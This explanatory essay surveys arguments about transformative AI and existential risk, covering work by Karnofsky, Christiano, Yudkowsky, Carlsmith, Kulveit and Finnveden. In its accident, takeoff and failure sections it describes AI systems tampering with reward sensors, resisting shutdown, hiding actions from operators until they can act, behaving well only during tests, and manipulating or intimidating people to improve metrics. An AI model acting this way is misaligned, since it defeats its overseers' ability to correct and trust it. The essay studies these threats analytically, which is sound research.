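The 5% in the example does not follow from the definition. Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be good on the whole, whether or not it became transformative. He mentioned better medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents, personalised education and faster science. Economic and technological development had mostly benefited people in the past, often despite gloomy predictions, and he expected many people to work on reducing the dangers once transformative AI was close. He needed further premises to argue that a large change could be a catastrophe, and he gave two main ones.

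One was misuse. If AI speeds up the development of an enormously powerful technology, a dictator, a terrorist group or anyone else who seeks power might get hold of it. He thought the possible damage was "nearly limitless" and might be permanent. This premise suits a definition based on effects, because the danger grows with the power of whatever AI helps people build. The AI does not need aims of its own, or to be especially clever outside its field.

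The other risk was accidents, which depend heavily on the details of the system. Karnofsky's example is a system that learns by reinforcement, adjusting its behaviour to get as much of a numerical reward as possible. DeepMind had trained a program this way to play Atari video games, with the score as its reward. Such a program can raise its score only by playing well. A more capable system, connected to the outside world, might find that it could alter the sensor that reports its reward to always show the maximum. This would be a correct solution by the terms of its training, and the system would then have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or undoing the change. Its makers might not notice the problem in testing, because the system might need a great deal of ability and real-world data before it could discover this solution.

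He thought a global disaster of this second kind was not very likely, because people would take measures to prevent it, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He also conceded that it "only makes sense for certain kinds of AI". Suppose that four of the ten percentage points in his forecast belong to systems that could cause such an accident, and the other six to narrow tools for biology, for example. A funder who multiplies the full 10% by the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence would then overstate the risk of accidents by a factor of 2.5. The narrow tools might still be misused, so the funder has to estimate the risks of accident and misuse separately.

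Karnofsky gave less attention to unemployment and inequality because he expected them to develop gradually, with chances to respond along the way, and thought they were less likely to become a global catastrophe. Speed therefore already affected how he ranked the dangers. He wrote that rapid and unexpected progress could amplify the risks. Such progress could happen if a few conceptual breakthroughs had very general uses, which was also his reason for thinking that transformative AI might come soon.

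Speed later became more important to Karnofsky's case. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he called "too fast" the central theme for him. He imagined a period of months or years between AI of nearly human ability and AI that advanced science and technology very rapidly. Without such rapid change, he said, things would be "a lot less scary", and he would be tempted to work on other problems and deal with those of AI as they came up. He thought AI could be dangerous even if it was no cleverer than the most capable humans, because people could make enormous numbers of copies of it. By then his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic. The interviewers worked for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy.

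### How large is an industrial revolution?

The rough definition is hard to apply without some idea of how much the industrial revolution changed. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, tried to find out. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for aspects of human well-being with estimates going back to 1000 BC, and settled on six measures:

- life expectancy at birth
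- output per person
- the share of people living in extreme poverty
- the energy that each person uses, in food, fuel and materials
- the share of people living in a democracy
- war-making capacity

The last is an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser used it as a stand-in for technological power in general. He reasoned that a society that can send bombs across the world in hours can send people and goods just as fast.

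Some time after 1800, all six measures rose sharply, except poverty, which fell sharply. Average life expectancy had varied by perhaps 5 years before then, but by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Curing every cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. In 1990 prices, world output per person was between about $90 and $200 a year until 1800, and reached $6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser concluded that no other transition in recorded history was remotely as large. He left out the agricultural revolution because most of it happened before written records began.

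His data are weaker than they look in the charts. Historians have no yearly figures for life expectancy and extreme poverty in the pre-industrial centuries, so he drew slowly changing lines, whose smoothness is partly his own choice. The estimates of energy use and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He found no usable long-run figures for happiness or the quality of relationships, and he gave up an attempt to chart slavery. He also assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution was the main reason for the improvements, while calling this "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". The page was a personal project and did not state Open Philanthropy's position. Still, the gap between 36 years and 5 is large enough that better data would be unlikely to reverse the main finding about size.

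On nearly all these measures, the largest change in recorded history was an improvement, so the finding does not show that large changes are dangerous. Muehlhauser therefore looked separately for disasters of comparable effect and found none. By his estimates, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people and Genghis Khan's conquests about 9.5%, and neither had a lasting effect on the long-run trends. The worst losses since industrialisation came from the First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which together killed about 4.1%.

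He then asked how many deaths it would take to return the world to pre-industrial conditions. With no precedent, he multiplied the 4.1% by four, "somewhat arbitrarily", to get 16.4%, and rounded this to 15% to avoid false precision. He would start to worry seriously if that share of the world's population died within three decades or less, which in 2017 meant about 1.1 billion people. He started from the modern figure because medieval societies may be a poor guide to how a fast-growing industrial economy would respond.

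No evidence supports the multiplier of four, and the claim that no disaster has ever killed so large a share depends on uncertain medieval figures. Muehlhauser's number for the Black Death is the geometric mean of a low estimate of 21 million deaths and a high one of 68 million. Effective Altruism Concepts puts the toll at roughly 15% of humanity. If that is right, the world has already suffered a loss as large as Muehlhauser's threshold and recovered from it. Deaths may also be the wrong measure. Muehlhauser noted that a worldwide authoritarian regime could do transformative harm without killing a billion people.

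### A term that people kept shrinking

In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. His charts show the second and third industrial revolutions as minor events compared with the change that followed the first. An AI boom as important as electrification or the computer might therefore be called a "fourth industrial revolution" and still fall well short of transformative AI.

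A footnote to the same post makes the forecast harder to test, because deciding in 2036 whether it came true may require another forecast. Muehlhauser explained that developments in AI might by then have more or less "locked in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, though people would not necessarily feel it yet. He compared this to 1810, when the effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed but most were still to come. The comparison is reasonable, since life expectancy and incomes rose mostly after the classic period of industrialisation. But nobody in 1810 could have shown that these later gains were guaranteed, and historians still disagree about what caused them.

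The term's meaning has kept changing. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a policy report from the Centre for Future Generations, quotes the 2016 definition alongside others that range from the reorganisation of some industries to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Open Philanthropy (2024) itself defined transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence, although Karnofsky had tried to avoid defining it by ability. The two 2016 posts still state the strong sense of the term most clearly, and the longer definition is specific enough to compare with what AI can now do.

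### The 2016 definition in December 2026

Just over half of Karnofsky's 20 years have passed. AI does not clearly meet any part of the longer definition, although it is much closer to meeting the part about paid work than it was in 2016.

| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can do all the work of scientists in developing another technology | unclear |
| People credit that technology as the main driver of a transition | not met |
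| AI can do most of the paid work of 2016, by jobs or by wages | not met |
| It can do this work without human help | met for a minority of the remote projects tested |
| It costs about as much as employing people | roughly met for those projects |
| Technology built around AI has driven a transition | not met |
| Such technology is already advanced enough to drive one | unclear |

The best direct evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on real freelance commissions in fields such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 240 projects, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000. An AI system attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with the professional's. When the test came out in October 2025, the best system did acceptable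 work on 2.5% of the projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026) covered the update in *Import AI 464* in July and gave the figure as 16.1%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the share may well be higher now.

That is a more than sixfold rise in under a year, but AI still fails on about five projects in six. Some of the failures are subtle. One client wanted a three-dimensional model of an engagement ring with a new stone, and Fable 5 produced a good-looking ring, but its prongs were so crude that no jeweller would deliver it. Another client asked for pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model it was supposed to be based on was misshapen.

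Cost is less of an obstacle. The average project was worth a little under $600 to the professional who did it, while the testers capped Fable 5 at $150 per attempt. Even if every attempt used the full $150 and a client discarded the failures, each acceptable result would cost about $950, which is arguably in the same range as the human price. The client would also have to pay someone to tell the successes from the failures. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety for this task passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

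AI does better on other tests. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* compares the index with a benchmark from OpenAI and attributes the large difference in results to the content and context of the tasks. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third, and warned that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole digital profession. The tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a professional's job is working out what needs doing. Remote work is also only part of the economy. In 2016 many of the world's workers were farming, building, driving, cleaning, working in shops or looking after people. Because office work tends to pay better, AI might cover work that earns half of the world's wages before it covered half of all jobs, but the evidence from freelance projects does not suggest that it is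 near either.

Some people disagree, at least about the related term AGI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reported that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia considered AGI achieved, while recent research papers held that it was not. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI, had rejected a similar claim at the start of the year and quoted OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is somewhat stricter than Karnofsky's similar condition on paid work, which required only that AI perform the tasks at a reasonable cost. A system that fails most freelance commissions does not meet OpenAI's definition.

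The condition on science is harder to judge because it combines an ability with an effect that people can judge only afterwards. The ability may exist before anyone recognises it. Proving a famous conjecture is evidence of scientific ability, but most technologies also need experiments, prototypes and many rounds of repair. Whether AI could do "all the necessary functions" of scientists therefore depends on the technology and on whether directing human technicians counts as help. One candidate is AI research itself, on which METR published measurements in 2026. No technology developed by AI alone has yet caused a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution.

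Surveillance and weapons raise the same difficulty. Both can matter enormously to the people they are used on without changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and Karnofsky listed advances in each among the developments that could be important even if they never became transformative. No technology of this kind has yet caused a change that large. Existing systems might do so if a powerful state used them as fully as possible, but that depends on politics as much as engineering, and the definition does not provide a way to tell.

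On the rough definition, AI's measured effects are still small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up 54% from a year earlier. That equals only about half a percent of the country's annual output. Freelancers also remain in demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. These small effects could still precede a transformation, since, as Muehlhauser points out in his footnote, British incomes in 1810 would not have revealed an industrial revolution to most observers. But those incomes would have looked much the same if no revolution had been coming.

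## From 2018: arguments for catastrophe without a sudden jump

In the classic account of catastrophe, one project's AI leaps so far ahead of everything else that nobody can correct its mistakes. From 2018, some members of the AI-risk community argued that such a sudden jump was unlikely. They then had to explain why AI might still cause an existential catastrophe if people had years to see it coming. Paul Christiano, who in 2014 had questioned Bostrom's idea of a decisive lead, wrote two of the most influential essays on these questions.

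### How fast is a slow takeoff?

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the best version. Somebody will therefore probably build an AI that is almost as good before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would be nearly as useful, so it would already have sped up economic growth and changed the balance of military power. The more intelligent system would arrive in a world that weaker systems had transformed, and its makers would have rivals close behind them.

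Christiano proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four years must end before that single year begins, because otherwise the final burst of growth would count towards both doublings. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, since 1.19⁴ is roughly 2, and output that doubles in one year grows by 100%. Even the earlier stage of a slow takeoff therefore means growth about five times as fast as today's 3% to 4%. Two hypothetical economies, both starting with an output of 100, illustrate the test.

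| Year | Growth, slow takeoff | Output | Growth, fast takeoff | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 4% | 104 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 4% | 108 |
| 3 | 25% | 144 | 4% | 112 |
| 4 | 50% | 217 | 4% | 117 |
| 5 | 100% | 433 | 100% | 234 |

Within five years, the slow-takeoff economy goes from nearly normal growth to doubling every year. Bostrom would have called this a moderate takeoff. The slow-takeoff economy is also larger than the fast-takeoff one in every year of the table. Members of LessWrong have complained that "slow" misleads people into expecting AI to arrive later. One of them, in a post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, would prefer "smooth" and "sharp".

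Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In a chat published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so world output would give no warning. Christiano had described the opposing view as expecting growth to leap from 3% a year to 3,000%.

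Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly weaker predecessor but denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much effect. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of our impact on the world. Christiano had already responded to this example that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies do try to make AI useful. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change in design can produce a very large gain in general ability.

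Another of his examples concerns an AI that wants to act against its operators. A system that can hide only 95% of what it is doing will wait, because the operators would catch it, but one that can hide everything will act. The two systems may be only hours apart in development, and the operators may see only good behaviour from the weaker one. This example weakens Christiano's case more than the chimpanzee example does, because it explains how a smooth rise in ability could lead to a sudden change in behaviour.

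Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI could transform the economy in time. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He did not trust governments to react sensibly to dramatic events, after they failed to build more vaccine factories during the Covid-19 pandemic.

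By December 2026, AI had become far more capable while world output had grown at close to its usual rate. Yudkowsky's account predicts this, but so does Christiano's for the years before a takeoff begins. The test does, however, make some forecasts inconsistent with each other. If output first doubles in a single year in 2031, a slow takeoff requires it to have doubled between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy within about five years must therefore expect either an almost immediate rise in growth or a fast takeoff.

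### What failure looks like

A slow takeoff gives people time to respond. In *What failure looks like* (March 2019), Christiano gave two reasons why they might still fail. Both assume that many firms and governments use AI and that nobody has found a reliable way to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend.

One danger comes from goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well when someone can check the result quickly. A police force can count reported crimes and ask people how safe they feel, but it is much harder to measure how much crime it has prevented. If the force uses an AI to improve its figures, the AI might begin by preventing crime, but eventually it might improve them more by hiding the force's failures, suppressing complaints and intimidating people. Companies seeking profit might increasingly manipulate customers and regulators.

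People would notice some of this and choose better measures. But as the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to help choose the measures, and that AI would also learn by trial and error from something easy to measure. Many people would grow richer for a while, so even well-informed people could disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano thought some states might slow down, but they would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. In the end, people would have little influence over the future, but there would be no single moment when they lost it.

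The other danger is that training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an influence-seeking AI has good reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that do. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such systems, since a capable one will behave well during the test. Christiano did not know how often training would produce them. He found it reassuring that training changes a system in small steps, so it might learn roughly the right goals before it was capable enough to benefit from pretending to have them.

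If influence-seeking systems did spread, they would cooperate until people could no longer recover from many of them failing at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then make some automated systems fail. The disruption would push others into conditions they had not been trained for, and the failures would spread. Recovery would be harder than after an ordinary industrial accident, because the influence-seeking systems would still be present and people would probably be unable to get rid of them. Or there might be no visible disaster, and generals might one day find that their automated forces ignored an order.

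So even a slow takeoff could end in a sudden loss of control. Small failures might not give enough warning. Christiano feared that if people were good at fixing them, they might never see a medium-sized failure alarming enough to make them act. He thought fast progress would make both dangers worse, but that spreading it over several years would not remove them. In replies to readers, he said the period in which people could still change course might be quite short. He also said that, in his median forecast, people solve the technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

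### Garfinkel's criticism

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the community had not examined its older arguments carefully enough. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, and a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he criticised Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments for relying on a sudden jump in ability without justifying it well enough. If ability grows gradually, a dangerous tendency should first appear in weaker systems, where it does less harm. Engineers could then learn from their mistakes, as they do with other technologies.

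AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, came to a similar conclusion about the jump itself. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. The group had found no convincing reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are extremely rare, though it considered the question open.

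Garfinkel's criticism weakens an argument for catastrophe, but does not show that AI will be safe. It means that anyone who expects a catastrophe without a sudden jump has to explain why people would not fix the problem when they first saw it. It does not affect Karnofsky's worry that people will misuse AI, or Christiano's two dangers.

Garfinkel, like several others, also suggested that the arguments for AI risk had drifted over time. This would be a bad sign if people had settled on the conclusion and kept looking for new reasons to believe it. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, agreed there had been some drift but thought the central idea had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if they had the wrong goals, they might have reasons to take power away from people.

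### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this idea into an argument whose premises people could dispute one at a time. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were.

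| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
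| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He based the figure for the first premise on his own forecast of AI progress and on research at Open Philanthropy. His main doubt about the second was that collections of specialised programs, none of which makes broad plans, might do most of the work people want from AI.

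The third premise compares two engineering problems. A system counts as safe here if it does not seek power in the situations it encounters, even if its goals are imperfect. Carlsmith thought that tests would reveal many unsafe systems before anyone used them, and that fear of lawsuits and regulation would discourage companies from taking risks. But some systems might deceive their testers, and others might be so profitable that their makers used them despite the danger, especially if competitors were doing the same.

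A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller incidents to come first, so the fourth premise holds only if people respond to them inadequately. He thought this was likely because many companies and governments would have access to the technology and some would be careless.

Speed matters most to the fifth premise. Carlsmith thought that people might well contain even serious failures, then recall products, pass laws and agree on international bans. Nuclear accidents had led some countries to build fewer reactors, and people had largely refrained from cloning humans. He also gave reasons these corrections might fail. AI might be improving too fast because AI was doing the research. Safer systems might be less capable or cost more, so that cautious users lost out to reckless ones. Or dangerous systems might behave well until it was too late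 to stop them.

He was surest of the final premise, though someone who expected AI systems to create a good future on their own might reject it.

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that did not fit every premise, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce a shift of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives under 2%. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

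A common objection to this method is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to make the answer too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People rarely feel sure enough to give a premise 99%, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion appears. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while ten give 35%. People may also forget how much the earlier premises should change their view of the later ones. For example, if AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the methods for controlling them have plainly failed. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the premises is false.

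Carlsmith accepted that all of these were real problems, but pointed out that an argument with few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his own argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had tried to make the two versions agree. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with, including friends and colleagues, were already concerned about it. The argument has been more influential than the number. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, uses claims closely related to his premises.

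### Decisive and accumulative risk

Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that seek power against people's wishes, but not a sudden jump. Some later writers dropped the power-seeking requirement too. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes an existential catastrophe. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse.

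Kasirzadeh explained accumulative risk by treating the world as a set of connected systems. A small failure in one spreads to others, as when a power station breaks down and overloads its neighbours. Feedback can then amplify the disturbance, and past a certain point the whole network fails. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which AI has made propaganda so convincing that reasonable public debate is nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories design new pathogens, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might survive any one of these problems, but all of them together might leave it unable to absorb even a modest further shock.

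This mechanism explains how a small shock could do enormous harm but not, by itself, why the survivors could never rebuild. It therefore supports claims of global catastrophic risk more clearly than claims of existential risk.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described how people could permanently lose control without any collapse. They argued that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because these systems cannot function without people. People also influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but much of this influence too depends on people being needed.

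Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies grow and ship coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because someone pays them to work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Most of the money would then no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

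Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly, and if its police were automated, it would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd. Culture also depends on people. A belief that destroys the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, but not if AI systems could keep spreading it.

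Kulveit and colleagues thought people might remain rich by today's standards while having almost no say in what happened. In a worse version, AI businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford necessities. Official statistics might show rapid growth in both cases. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so safer AI systems would not be enough to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control in its classification of AI disasters, and puts more weight on managing how society adopts AI and on meeting people's basic needs.

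Karnofsky expected people to have chances to respond to unemployment and inequality, but *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the process causing the harm also takes away people's means of responding.

### Would people notice and correct course?

An obvious objection is that people would see what was happening and stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that could slow the process. People who lose jobs or freedom organise, as when English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier ones. Jedlička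 also doubted that the process would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions.

Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that people could notice the problem and still fail to solve it, because each remedy relies more on another system that is also changing. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty but makes them dependent on the government, which no longer depends on them. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Any country that limits AI risks falling behind its rivals, as Christiano had also argued.

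The historical cases give some support to both sides. They show that people resist, but Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect. Factories at the time could not run without workers. Later labour movements won a great deal, but they too did so while employers and armies needed many people. If people have power because they are needed, the best time to change course is before AI has replaced most of them, which is also when the harm is still small and the benefits of AI are easy to see.

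The reply is much weaker if AI never replaces most people. Even in a country where AI did all the office work, a government that needed nurses, electricians or soldiers would still have to take their demands seriously if they went on strike.

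## From 2019: what makes a change irreversible

The loss of human influence to AI is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI did not include permanence, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone made something close to it central to their definition in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone began with four existing definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's. The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the term to AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition depends on ability, so a chatbot that writes poems and fixes code qualifies even if it changes nobody's life, and a superintelligence that remade the world would not. Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, defined the term by whether AI could radically change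 welfare, wealth or power. A surveillance system that made a dictator impossible to remove might qualify without affecting economic growth. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe later returned to the industrial revolution as the standard, but required only that the long-term effects "may be as profound". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found all four definitions ambiguous. None specifies how radical a change has to be, or what would make it comparable to the industrial revolution.

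### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone took their idea of an irreversible change from the economist Aviel Verbruggen. Such a change has long-lasting effects, cannot be undone except perhaps at enormous cost, and adds, removes or harms something irreplaceable. Nobody can be sure that a change will never be undone, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone settled for "practically irreversible" change, which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available once it has happened. For example, getting rid of electricity now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people by disrupting health care and trade. Governments could dismantle every nuclear weapon, but people would still know how to build them.

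They thought that every transformative change is practically irreversible. They divided such changes into three levels, based on how many areas of life a change affects and how extreme it is.

| Level | The change AI could cause | Historical comparison | AI that might cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | practically irreversible, mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | nuclear weapons | mass surveillance, drone swarms |
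| Transformative AI | practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | electricity, the internal combustion engine | language models, systems that learn from past records to make decisions |
| Radically transformative AI | as broad, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being | the agricultural and industrial revolutions | systems that together do most paid work or much of science |

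The middle level has the same name as Karnofsky's category but a much lower threshold. AI as important as electricity would count as transformative for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone but not for Karnofsky, whose category matches their top level. In a later version of the paper, they wrote that transformative AI might plausibly arise over the next decade. They meant something comparable to electricity, but a reader who knew only the 2016 definition would take this as a forecast of a new industrial revolution. Conversely, someone who has learned that transformative AI resembles electricity may be baffled that anyone connects it with human extinction.

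They set the lower threshold so that the many researchers who thought radically transformative AI was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible, could join the discussion. Their definitions also require only the *potential* to cause such a change, while Karnofsky's requires that the AI actually cause it. Today's language models arguably count as transformative AI under their definitions, but not clearly under his.

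A higher level does not mean greater danger. Nuclear weapons are on the lowest level, and a pathogen designed with the help of AI could kill nearly everyone without AI becoming a general-purpose technology. The levels also don't have to come in order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone pointed out that a sudden technical advance might cause radical change without any smaller changes beforehand as a warning.

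### Irreversible change and permanent loss

The adoption of electricity is practically irreversible, and hardly anyone wants to undo it. An argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe therefore has to show several things besides irreversibility.

A "practically irreversible" change may not be permanent, because the term refers to what people can do at the time, and later generations may be able to do more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that radically transformative AI might undo changes that had seemed irreversible, such as the inequalities that colonialism left behind. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, has to remain beyond repair.

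The change also has to prevent humanity from achieving most of what it otherwise might have. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is still standard although many people think other layouts are better. Hunters wiped out the great auk, and nobody has brought it back. Both changes have proved very hard to reverse, and the extinction was a loss, but neither did much to limit humanity's future.

Finally, people must lose the ability to correct what goes wrong. Since electrification, people have changed who owns the power stations, what fuel they burn and which homes they supply. They can deal with much of the harm from electricity without giving it up. A worldwide regime that nobody could ever remove or persuade would take that ability away, even if it used no technology that people wanted to abolish.

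A state of affairs that becomes fixed for a very long time is usually called lock-in. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave it an important place in *The Precipice* (2020), which counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. A dystopia might last because a small group enforces it, because people cannot escape a situation that none of them wants, or because most people want it and never discover their mistake.

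In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, compared society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical post on the blog Crooked Timber, identifies three contentious claims behind the comparison: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to go from malleable to rigid. MacAskill wanted society to stay malleable. Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, explains that he thought people now should avoid fixing values for future generations because those generations would probably have better moral insight.

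Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) proposed in *AGI and Lock-in* that a feature of the future is locked in once people's uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply, because far fewer outcomes remain likely. Human extinction is one example. Ord had described lock-in as the point when key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change, but this leaves open who is unable to change them. If a dictator could restore elections but was certain never to do so, the regime would be locked in under the 2022 definition. It might not count as practically irreversible under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, because one person could end it.

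One drawback of the newer definition, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged, is that it does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its values from one that has reflected for centuries and is now unlikely to change its mind. Lock-in also need not be bad. They thought it might be good to protect basic human rights for a very long time.

### How AI could preserve a goal

Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to enforce its constitution forever. Until now, such plans have failed partly because later readers interpret a text differently, officials have their own aims, and rulers die. Finnveden and colleagues described how AGI might deal with these problems.

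The government would first need to record exactly what it wanted. Writing preserves only a little of what the writer thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem raised by a new technology. An AI could learn in great detail what the regime's founders meant and answer new questions as they would have. The government could then store identical copies of the AI around the world.

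Random errors in the copies are easy to correct. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the errors are independent, most of the copies will have it wrong in about three cases per million. With five copies, this falls to about one in a hundred million. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the government would spread them out.

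Next, AI would have to take over the army, the police and every industry the government could not survive without. The government would need to be sure that these systems shared its aim. Making AI pursue the aims people intend is called alignment, and nobody can yet do it reliably. Finnveden and colleagues thought a dominant government would face an easier version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive because the government could ban competitors. The founders might also accept an AI that shared most of their values, because human successors might share fewer.

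A copied AI's aims can still change as it learns about the world. To prevent this, the government could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult decision and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders and check whether they agreed. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compared consulting the original AI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The AI systems that did everyday work would have supervisors and would often be reset to an earlier state that had passed thorough tests. If some line of thought kept changing the AI's mind, the government could forbid anyone to pursue it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

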